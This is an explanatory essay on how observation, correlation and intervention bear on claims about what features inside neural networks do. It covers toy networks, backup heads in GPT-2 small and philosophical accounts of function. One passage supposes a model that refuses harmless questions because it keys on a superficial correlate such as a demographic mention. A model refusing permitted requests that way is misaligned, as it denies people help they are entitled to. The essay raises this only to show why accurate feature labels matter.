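# What observation, correlation and intervention can show about the function of features inside neural networks

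## Internal features and three kinds of evidence about them

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers design the form of the arithmetic, but training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by automatically adjusting them in small steps until the network does well on a large set of examples. Large models have billions of weights, and because nobody picks them one by one, nobody knows beforehand what the intermediate results of the arithmetic stand for. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its interpretability research, gives the motive for this work: "nobody really knows how they work internally".

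Researchers look for parts of the network whose values follow some pattern, and label them. They might say that one neuron "detects" dogs or that an attention head "copies" names. Many such labels are function claims, meaning claims about what a part does in the network rather than what it correlates with. A function claim can easily be stronger than the evidence for it.

### Layers, neurons, directions and heads

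A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. The activation of any part of the network is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between a model's input words and its output words. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list at every layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers. A prompt of ten tokens therefore yields 92,160 numbers, counting only what each layer passes on. Recording these numbers is trivial, as Munigety (2026) remarks in *From Correlation to Cause*, but interpreting them is hard.

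A neuron is a single entry in such a list, so its activation on any one token is a single number. Neurons are convenient to study because a researcher can examine them one at a time, but many are hard to label. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, to animal names and to one-digit numbers. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and no short description fits it.

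One way around the difficulty is to study directions. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and the direction gives them weights 0.6 and 0.8, the activation along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The researcher has to find these weights, which are separate from the network's own. They can be worth finding because a network may store a property cleanly along a direction that spans several neurons, which makes each neuron hard to interpret on its own.

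Networks may also store more properties than they have neurons, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, which packs two yes-or-no properties into one number by subtracting the second from the first. A value of 1 means that only the first property is present, −1 means that only the second is, and 0 means that either neither or both are. If each property appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on only one in ten thousand, so storing them in half the space rarely causes confusion.

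Attention heads move information between tokens. Most current language models are transformers, which have several of these heads in each layer. For each token, a head in a model such as GPT-2 computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that token and the ones before it, and uses them to mix information from those positions into the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. A head's output is a list of numbers, so a single head can take part in several unrelated operations at once, and Mueller, Brinkmann and their co-authors warn that a researcher typically cannot establish its roles from its activations alone.

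Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for finding directions automatically. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. On each input it converts the activation list *a* into a longer list of strengths *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation *â* from the entries that are not. Training minimises

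‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

where the first term is the error of the rebuilt list and the second is a penalty that pushes strengths towards zero; λ sets the balance. Each dictionary entry has a direction, and researchers refer to it as an SAE feature. To label one, they (or a language model working for them) read the passages on which its strength is highest and write down what those passages have in common. A newer method dispenses with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. The descriptions are readable, though Munigety notes that some contain plainly false statements about the text that the model was processing.

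The word "feature" has come to mean several things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count four uses of it in the field: neurons, directions, dictionary entries and the components of larger circuits. Researchers can access all of these from outside the network. In that broad sense, a feature is any part of a network's internal state that a researcher can measure and change, including attention patterns, whether or not it has a meaning that people would recognise.

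Features are worth labeling because labels help predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. Suppose a model refuses a request. Mueller and colleagues ask whether the refusal depended on an internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial correlate of toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Models of these two kinds behave alike on many test prompts, and a wrong label hides the difference between them. In new situations, the first kind will probably still behave sensibly, but the second will refuse harmless questions from the people it ought to serve.

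### Seeing, doing and imagining

Three kinds of evidence bear on such a label. Passive observation means recording a model's activations, attention or weights without changing anything. For example, a researcher might run the model on some sentences and note where a neuron's activation is high. Correlation means comparing many such records with something else, usually a property of the input. If a neuron averages 4.0 on French sentences and 0.1 on all others, its activation correlates with French. Researchers usually look for correlations with a probe, a small predictor that learns to read a property of the input from the activations. A property is decodable if a probe can read it, whether or not the network uses it.

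Intervention means changing the feature while the model runs and letting the rest of the computation continue from the changed value. In ablation the researcher removes the feature's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Other interventions put something in, either an activation from a run on a different input (activation patching) or a chosen direction (steering). The usual measure of the result is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

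IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *m* is a measurement of the output on input *x*, *z*₁ is the feature's value without intervention, and *z*₂ is the value the researcher sets it to.

The "do" in that formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) separates three questions about any A and B. The first is whether A goes with B, as when a doctor asks how likely a disease is, given a symptom. The second is whether changing A changes B, as when someone with a headache asks whether an aspirin will cure it. The third is whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different, as when someone whose headache stopped after they took an aspirin asks whether it would have stopped anyway.

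Answering the first question does not answer the second. People who take aspirin have more headaches than people who do not, so records of who took aspirin would link it to headaches. More records of the same kind would only measure that link more precisely. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and that passive data cannot show what an action would do "regardless of how big the data".

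Passive observation and correlation therefore address Pearl's first question, and only intervention addresses the second. Joshi and colleagues apply this distinction to refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. To say that changing those activations changes refusal, the researcher has to change them, and the finding then covers only the conditions tested. Different kinds of evidence can also point to different parts of a model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed each of a translation model's 48 attention heads in turn. The heads whose removal did the most damage did not always have the attention patterns that people found easiest to read.

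Pearl's third question is easier to answer for neural networks than for patients. A doctor cannot rerun last night's headache without the aspirin, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, concludes that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. Two years later, Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, take the stricter view that a claim about a single case needs a model of what stays fixed, which patching alone does not supply. Much of the disagreement goes away if the question is about specific activation values. A rerun can show whether the output on this prompt would have differed had this neuron been at zero, provided any random choices stay the same. But to find out whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful, somebody must first say which activations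 would then have been different.

Published claims often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with the method behind it. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. This figure is rough because language models did most of the classifying, under human oversight, and the result depended heavily on how the models interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely.

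### What the evidence ranges over

Pearl's questions distinguish kinds of evidence, but not what the evidence is about. A researcher can measure a correlation across the inputs to one finished model or across a hundred separately trained models, and only the second can show whether a feature tends to accompany an ability in models generally. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that engineers save during a training run, fall between these two cases. To get many models, researchers usually repeat the training with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run.

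| | Inputs to one trained model | Checkpoints of one training run | Many trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive observation** | Record where a neuron is active | Note when the feature first appears | See whether it forms under other seeds |
| **Correlation** | Probe for a property across inputs | Compare the growth of the feature with the growth of the skill | Ask whether models with a stronger feature perform better |
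| **Intervention** | Remove the feature and rerun | Remove it at successive checkpoints, or suppress it as training proceeds | Repeat the removal in each model, or train many models without the feature |

Most interpretability results belong in the left-hand column. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) belongs in the right-hand one. It reports removing a whole group of attention heads from each of several models, with the group chosen from that model's own wiring, and measures how much of the model's gain from induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) is lost. Repeating the test across models guards against a finding that holds for one model by accident, though the test still covers only finished models.

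Training a network without a component and removing the component after training are different interventions, and their results can differ widely. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) makes this distinction for language models with under a billion weights. It notes that the damage from removal shows how sensitive the existing model is, and that a smaller model trained from scratch might do much better. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) measures the gap in networks that label the elements of a sequence, and finds that the two tests differ roughly tenfold in some of them. Removing the component from the trained network also cuts a path that other parts share, so the measured damage includes the loss of that path as well as the loss of the component.

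### Five units that all carry the answer

A network small enough to check by hand shows how far the kinds of evidence can part company even within the left-hand column. Its input *x* is either 0 or 1. It has five hidden units. A, B, C and D each equal *x*, and E equals −*x*. The output is 1 when

max(A, B) + D + E ≥ 0.5

and 0 otherwise. C has no outgoing connection. With *x* = 1 the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the output is 1; with *x* = 0 everything is zero and so is the output. The network copies its input.

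Suppose a researcher records the five units on both inputs. A, B, C and D read 0 and then 1, a perfect correlation with the input and with the output. E reads 0 and then −1, which is just as informative with the sign reversed. A probe on any one of them recovers *x* without error. C scores as well as the rest although it cannot affect anything, and running the same two inputs a million times would not change that. (Inspecting the weights would expose C, and in fact solve the whole puzzle, but only because the network is so small. In a real model nearly every unit feeds into hundreds of others.)

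So the researcher turns to ablation and sets units to zero on the input *x* = 1.

| Units set to zero | max(A, B) | D | E | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | **0** |
| E alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D and E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | **0** |
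| A, B and E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In single removals, D has an indirect effect of 1 and the other four have none. But the network still copies its input perfectly when D and E are removed together, so D is needed only to offset E. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the single removals that D carries the answer and that A, B, C and E are idle. A and B each look as useless as C when removed alone, but removing both changes the output. In the last row, where A, B and E are all removed, D does carry the answer by itself. We can describe the intact network as A and B producing the output while D and E cancel each other, or as D producing it while E cancels A and B. The problem of identifiability is whether evidence from one model can ever decide between such descriptions.

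The same network shows how Pearl's second question differs from his third. If both inputs are equally common, removing D lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent on average across cases. In individual cases, removing D flips the output when *x* = 1 but changes nothing when *x* = 0, because D is already zero.

Philosophers call the situation of A and B overdetermination. In the example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. It would have shattered even if one of them had not thrown, so a test that withdraws one throw at a time finds no cause. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a general version for circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a task. When either of two parts is enough, as in max(A, B), methods that remove signals cannot recover the whole arrangement,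 but methods that add signals can. Here, forcing A, B or D to 1 on the input *x* = 0 flips the output.

A toy example can make redundancy look more common than it is. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect often add up, so that removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Researchers have, however, documented backups, which are parts that contribute little until another part fails. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. After a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody, the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute heavily to that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting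 margin of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven single removals added up.

SAE features on the same task behave in a similar way. Munigety found fifteen features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the matching name, as expected from the feature's label, but the model still chose correctly on 98 per cent of prompts after all fifteen were removed.

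Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant part on any score based only on three measurements in the intact network: the part's activation, the effect of changing it slightly, and the effect of removing it alone. A and C are such a pair. They have the same activation on every input, and neither slightly changing one of them nor removing it alters the output. Setting each to 1 on the input *x* = 0 does distinguish them, because this changes the output for A but not for C. Removal distinguishes them only once B has been removed too. Removing every combination of parts would expose such backups, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger combinations soon become too numerous to test. Gong and colleagues instead start with a set of heads already known to matter, remove it, and look for other heads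 whose importance has grown. Given one of the eight documented backups and a head that is not among them, this method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best score taken from the intact model.

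## What it means to say that a feature has a function

A backup head in GPT-2 small can supply the right name, but it contributes little while the main heads are intact. Whether supplying the name is its function depends on what "function" means. Researchers use "this feature does X" for at least five different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Five claims about a French neuron

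Suppose a language model continues French text in French, and one of its neurons fires on French text, meaning that its activation is high there and low elsewhere. The claim that this neuron "detects French" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | For the French neuron |
|---|---|
| **Information** | Its activation differs between French and other text |
| **Use** | Later layers compute something from that difference |
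| **Run-time necessity** | Without the neuron, the trained model no longer continues French text in French |
| **Learning necessity** | The model would not have learned to do so if the neuron had not formed |
| **Selection** | The neuron came to fire on French because firing on French lowered the training error |

Each claim can be true while the next one down is false.

A neuron can carry information about French even if no later layer takes input from it, as with unit C in the five-unit network. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, warn that the network may not have produced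 the information. The words of a sentence reveal its language, so a simple predictor could probably identify French directly from the input. They call a property "learned" only if no equally simple predictor can identify it from the input.

Later layers can use a neuron's output even when the behaviour does not depend on it. Suppose that on French text one neuron adds 2 points to the score of French words, a second neuron adds another 2, and French words need 1.5 points to overtake English ones. Removing the first neuron lowers the total from 4 to 2, so later layers were using its signal, but the model continues in French because 2 points are still enough.

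Even if the trained model had no second neuron and therefore needed the first, it might not have needed the first in order to learn. If a researcher holds that neuron at zero from the first step of training, another neuron may come to carry the signal instead. Whether a feature is necessary for learning depends heavily on what counts as the same feature. If the feature is this particular neuron, it will rarely be necessary, because the neurons in a layer start out more or less interchangeable. If the feature is any direction that separates French from other text, the claim that it is necessary is more interesting but much harder to test, because the researcher would have to keep every such direction from forming.

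Finally, a model may need a feature to learn something even though the feature formed for another reason. Suppose training starts with English text containing names like Zoë and André, and a neuron comes to respond to accented letters because this helps the model spell the names. The neuron would already fire on French, though the training data has not yet included any. When French text appears later in training, the model learns to continue it by building on this neuron. Without the neuron, training would have ended before the model learned to do this. The neuron was necessary for learning French, but helping with French is not why it came to fire on French text.

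However, a feature can have a function in one of the table's later senses without having one in the earlier senses. For example, a feature can have formed because it helped during training but have no use in the finished model. A feature can also be necessary for training but unnecessary in the finished model.

### Function as a contribution to a capacity

Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of function. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function by its role in explaining how a system can do something. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks are done in the right order; a worker's function is the task that this explanation relies on. More precisely, part *x* functions as a φ in system *s*, relative to an explanation of how *s* can ψ, if *x* can φ in *s* and the explanation is adequate and relies partly on that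 fact. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and waste.

For example, we might explain how the model continues French text by saying that the French neuron signals that the text is French, an attention head carries this signal to the last token, and a later layer raises the scores of French words. Relative to that explanation, the neuron functions as a language detector.

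An obvious worry about Cummins's account is that everything a part does contributes to something, so every effect would count as a function. The heart's thumping, for example, contributes to the noise of the circulatory system. Cummins concedes that there is no sharp line, but answers that a functional explanation is more worth giving the simpler the parts' abilities are than the ability of the whole, the more they differ from that ability in kind, and the more complex the organisation of the parts is. The thumping example, where sounds just add up to a louder sound, does badly on all three criteria. The statement that the French neuron has the function of raising its layer's average activation may well be true, but it would do badly too.

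On Cummins's definition, something can have a function without being necessary. He argues that the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though the right kidney would normally be enough. If function required necessity, scientists who had discovered only the left kidney would have been wrong about its function because of an organ they had never seen. By the same reasoning, a feature may still have a function even if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Cummins's notion of function is closest to the use claim, but it also includes an explanation.

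Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, points out that an explanation of this kind must specify which effect it explains, as well as the inputs and background conditions it assumes. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. The background conditions include a level floor and a supply of water, and they exclude a repairman's hand in the works. Nothing in the machine itself settles these choices, so whoever explains it must make them. A function claim about a language model likewise needs a stated behaviour and a stated range of text. Ablation raises a further difficulty because forcing an activation to zero may put the network outside the conditions that the explanation assumed, as the repairman's hand does to the machine.

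### Function as the reason a part is there

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so on this view pumping is the heart's function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with changing the direction of the debate. Cummins objected that Wright's sense of "because" needed explaining as much as "function" did.

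Ruth Millikan defined function in terms of history in 1984, and restated the definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Roughly, an item has the "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F. Your heart has the function of pumping because your ancestors' hearts pumped, and their pumping is part of why you, and so your heart, exist.

The two accounts disagree about some cases. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its proper function, but it has no such function on Cummins's account, which requires a present ability. Millikan gives the opposite case of a molecule-for-molecule double of you that forms by chance. Its heart pumps, so it functions as a pump on Cummins's account, but it has no proper function because it has no history. Millikan accepts this result and regards both notions as legitimate as long as people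 don't confuse them.

Cummins and Millikan disagree over whether selection can explain why an organism has a part. Cummins says it cannot, because the genetic plan puts the part there, whatever the part does. His evidence is the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Marine species have it too, although their problem is too little water. Millikan replies that nothing has only one cause. If a trait made the difference between life and death for some ancestors, it is one reason their descendants exist and have it. Her reply seems right for lineages.

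Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, combines the two accounts. In his account, a trait's proper functions are the functions, in Cummins's sense, that help explain how its bearers' ancestors survived and reproduced. A liver can house parasitic flukes, which helps explain how the body can die of them, but not why animals have livers.

### Whether training selects features

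Training looks like a selection process. It measures the network's error on examples with a number called the loss, *L*. For each weight *w* it then calculates the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly, and it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. Repeating this many times is gradient descent. The argument that it gives features selected functions has four premises.

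1. A feature has the selected function F if earlier versions of it did F and the feature is there, in its present form, because they did.
2. Gradient descent changes weights according to the effect of the change on the loss.
3. Each step copies the weights of the previous step with small changes, so a feature at one step descends from a feature at the step before.
4. At some steps the neuron's firing on French lowered the loss, and training strengthened that response for this reason.

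If all four hold, the neuron has the selected function of signalling French.

The smallest case has two weights, *u* and *v*. On French text, the neuron's activation is *u*, and the neuron adds *uv* to the score of French words. The target score is 1, so let the loss be (*uv* − 1)². With *u* = *v* = 0.5, the loss is 0.5625. The gradient for *u* is 2(*uv* − 1)*v* = −0.75, and the gradient for *v* is the same by symmetry. A gradient descent step with learning rate η = 0.1 raises both weights to 0.575 and reduces the loss to 0.448.

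The gradient for *u* has *v* as a factor, so the training step would leave *u* unchanged if *v* were zero. Training therefore strengthens the neuron's response to French because that response already raises the score of French words. So premise 4 is true in this network.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Natural selection works on populations, and in *Biofunctions* Millikan requires that the trait won out over actual competitors. Gradient descent usually trains a single network with no competitors. The gradient compares that network with slightly different ones, but nobody builds them. Buller distinguishes a strong theory of this family, which requires selection, from a weak one, which requires only a past contribution to fitness. Training meets the weak standard fairly easily. Whether it meets the strong one depends on whether these unbuilt networks count as competitors, and I know of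 no fact about networks that would settle that.

Premise 4 is a claim about the network's history, which the finished weights do not record. A run that starts at *u* = *v* = 0.5 and a run that starts at 0.9 both end at *u* = *v* = 1. Training built half of the neuron's response in one run and a tenth of it in the other, yet the two finished networks are identical. Biologists have a similar problem. According to Amundson and Lauder (1994), they recognise that it is virtually impossible to identify past selection on a particular structure. Engineers can save checkpoints and run the training again, but a researcher who has only the final weights faces the same difficulty as the biologist.

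### All the weights change at once

One objection to premise 4 is that every step changes all the weights together, so that no single feature can take credit for the improvement. In the two-weight network, changing *u* alone would have cut the loss by 0.0548, and so would changing *v* alone. Changing both cut it by 0.1144, which is 0.0047 more than the sum. About 96 per cent of the improvement therefore divides cleanly between the two weights, and the share grows as the step size shrinks. For any number of weights and a small enough step, the change in the loss is approximately

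Δ*L* ≈ −η Σ (∂*L*/∂*wᵢ*)²

with one term for each weight.

This answers the objection for weights over a single step, but claims about function concern features over a whole training run. In a large model, one weight affects many features. Over thousands of steps, the growth of *u* also depends on *v* and the growth of *v* depends on *u*, so the final result has to be attributed to both together. It may often be more accurate to say that training selected a pathway than that it selected a neuron.

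### By-products

Useful changes also bring useless ones with them. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) illustrates this with spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces left where round arches meet beneath a dome. Anybody who puts a dome on round arches gets spandrels. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, artists filled these existing spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor could think the architect had planned the building around them.

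"The Spandrels of San Marco", by Gould and Lewontin, criticized the habit of dividing an organism into traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. Gould later stressed in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper accepted natural selection and rejected only the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms. A researcher who goes through a network neuron by neuron and assigns each one a function risks the same mistake.

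The small network would have a by-product if a second neuron took its input through the same weight *u* but had no connection to the output. When training raised *u* from 0.5 to 0.575, both neurons would respond more strongly to French by the same amount, but only the first neuron's response would improve the output. In terms that Millikan borrows from the philosopher Elliott Sober, training would select both responses but select *for* only the first.

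A by-product can later acquire a function. Suppose instead that the second neuron is connected to the output with a weight of zero. The same training step would raise that weight to 0.075, because the neuron already carries a helpful signal, and the output would then depend on the neuron. Griffiths describes the biological counterpart, in which traits spread as side-effects of useful ones and acquire a function only later. Such a feature has a function in Cummins's sense as soon as the network uses it. It still originated as a by-product, although later training may strengthen it for its new use.

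### Uses that lapse

A feature that evolved because it was useful can also stop being useful, so an adaptation may no longer be adaptive. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which evolved because it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors to digest cellulose, something we no longer need to do. Conversely, reading is highly useful, but natural selection did not produce the ability for that purpose.

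A French neuron might become vestigial if it gave the model a crude signal early in training and a more precise group of neurons later took over. The selection claim would then be true of the neuron, but the use claim would be false. Once the output no longer depends on the neuron, the gradient through it is zero, so gradient descent alone does not remove it. Many training runs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would slowly remove it. Training experiments have looked for vestigial features.

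Some philosophers try to exclude vestiges by counting only recent selection. Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a useful trait may not have undergone recent selection, for instance because no variants arose. This objection is especially strong for networks. At *u* = *v* = 1, both gradients are zero because no small change would reduce the loss, yet removing the neuron would raise the loss from 0 to 1. A test based on recent gradients would therefore misclassify the neuron as a vestige. Schwartz proposes asking instead whether the trait has remained useful, which a researcher could test in a network by removing the feature at recent checkpoints.

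### When a feature can be wrong

"Represents" is a stronger word than "carries information about". Millière and Buckner report three criteria that Harding set out in 2023 for saying that an activation pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner note that ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first criterion.

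Suppose the French neuron fires on an English menu full of French dish names, and the model continues the menu in French. Whether the neuron misrepresented the text depends on what it is supposed to do. If its job is to signal French *words*, it fired correctly, and the error lies in how later layers used the signal. Cummins's account provides no standard for what the neuron is supposed to do, since it describes only what parts are able to do, and Millikan stresses that functions of Cummins's kind do not contrast with malfunctions. Selected functions do provide a standard, because an item can fail to do what its predecessors did. Anyone who wants the standard to come from the network itself rather than from the researcher's label therefore has some reason to care about training history.

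### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a more technical scale, with six levels.

| Level | What it requires | For a French feature |
|---|---|---|
| **L1: representation** | Some predictor does better with the activations than without them | Guesses about the language improve |
| **L2: accessibility** | A stated class of predictors reads the property to within a stated error | A linear probe is almost always right |
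| **L3: identification** | A method recovers the feature's direction, apart from its order, sign and scale | An SAE entry matches the network's own French direction |
| **L4: functional substitution** | Behaviour survives when a reconstruction replaces the activations | The model still continues in French when it runs on the SAE's output |
| **L5: causal deployment** | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing it lowers the scores of French words through the layer that the explanation names |
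| **L6: mechanistic faithfulness** | The explanation predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it | It predicts what happens on mixed French and English text with one attention head switched off |

L1 and L2 divide the information claim in two, and L2 depends heavily on the class of predictors. Suppose the two rare properties that share a single number, one subtracted from the other, each appear on one input in a hundred. A simple nonlinear predictor then explains about 99 per cent of the variation in either property, but the best linear one explains only half. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

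The levels also do not imply one another in sequence. A probe may read a property well even though the activations do not determine which directions the network uses, which gives L2 without L3. A reconstruction may preserve behaviour but produce it by a different computation, which gives L4 without L6. L5 is closest to the claim that the network uses the feature, and it can also provide evidence that the feature is necessary at run time if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. All six levels concern the trained network, so even a feature that reached L6 may not have been needed for learning, or may have begun as a by-product.

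## What looking at one trained model can show

Most feature labels come from observing a trained model. For example, a researcher notices that a neuron fires on French text and labels it "French". This is evidence that the neuron's activity carries information about whether text is French, at least for the text the researcher examined. But readers tend to take the label to mean that the model uses or needs the neuron to process French, which nobody has tested.

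### How researchers look

The simplest method is to sort real inputs by how strongly they activate a neuron. The researcher runs the model on a large collection of sentences or images, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at the ten or twenty with the highest activations. If nearly all of them are in French, the researcher labels the neuron "French". This shows only that the top inputs in that collection have something in common. Ten sentences out of 100,000 are 0.01 per cent of the collection, and the neuron may respond moderately to thousands of sentences of another kind.

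With image networks, researchers can also construct an input instead of searching for one. They start from random pixels *x*, calculate how the neuron's activation *a* would change with each pixel, and shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*

After many repetitions, the result is an image that strongly excites the neuron. Researchers call this method feature visualisation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that, unlike sorting, it shows a cause of the neuron's firing and not just something that accompanies the cause, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation.

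The optimised image may still look unlike any input the neuron receives in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like television static. If the neuron's activation measures how probable an image is as noise, the optimised image is a plain grey square, because mid-grey is the most probable value for each pixel. Real noise practically never produces such an image.

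Attention maps draw a head's attention pattern as lines between words, thicker where the weight is larger. Somebody who sees thick lines running from verbs to their objects may conclude that the head's job is to find objects. The head's output at token *i*, however, is

Σ *αᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

where the *αᵢⱼ* are the attention weights, which add up to 1, and *vⱼ* is what the head takes from token *j*. The map shows *α* and omits *v*. Treating *v* as a single number for simplicity, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token with *v* = 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on a token with *v* = 5. The thick line contributes 0.09 to the output and the thin one 0.5.

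SAE features are too numerous for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for scoring the labels, called fuzzing. Software marks words in a set of passages. A marking is correct if the feature is active on the marked words, and some of the markings are deliberately incorrect. A language model is given the label and judges which markings are correct. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random correct marking above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score means that the label predicts where the feature is active, but the test doesn't measure what later layers do with the feature.

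### Why a pattern is weak evidence of function

We would expect a clear pattern if the network uses the feature, but we would also expect one in several other situations. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after the observation. We multiply the explanation's prior probability by the chance of the observation if that explanation is true, then divide by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

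| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of a clear pattern | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses the feature | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| The feature is a by-product | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| The feature is vestigial | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| The feature has no stable meaning, but the collection of inputs clusters by topic | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| The top inputs are a jumble, but the researcher expects a pattern | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
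| Total | 1.00 | | 0.815 |

Seeing the pattern should raise the researcher's estimate of the probability of use from 30 per cent to 0.270 / 0.815, or 33 per cent.

Better observation can raise the probability of use only so far. Suppose the researcher checks several collections and has colleagues judge the inputs blind, and this completely rules out the last two rows. The probability of use rises to 0.270 / 0.540, or 50 per cent. Observing more activations cannot raise it further, because the pattern is just as likely if the feature is a by-product or a vestige as if it is used.

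The figure of 0.90 for by-products is open to challenge, because training might sharpen the features a network uses and leave by-products blurred. A very clean pattern would then be some evidence that the network uses the feature. This is plausible for some by-products, but it is wrong for those like the second French neuron, which had the same input weight as the useful neuron and so responded identically.

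### The missing history

By-products and vestiges differ from used features in how they arose or what has happened to them since. Naomi Saphra argues from this difference in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), her name for studying a model's final state and ignoring its development. She writes that Europeans believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest felt honoured by the guest and fed the chick out of hospitality. They had observed the feeding correctly, but without an evolutionary account of the cuckoo, they could not easily recognise the host as the victim of a parasite.

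Saphra thinks that researchers tell similar stories about neurons and attention patterns that are easy to read. Some of these may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects that never had a use. She expects vestiges in language models because early in training they behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and they learn more complex linguistic patterns later. Features that served the early strategy could outlast it. This is a reason to look for vestiges, but it isn't evidence that any particular feature is one.

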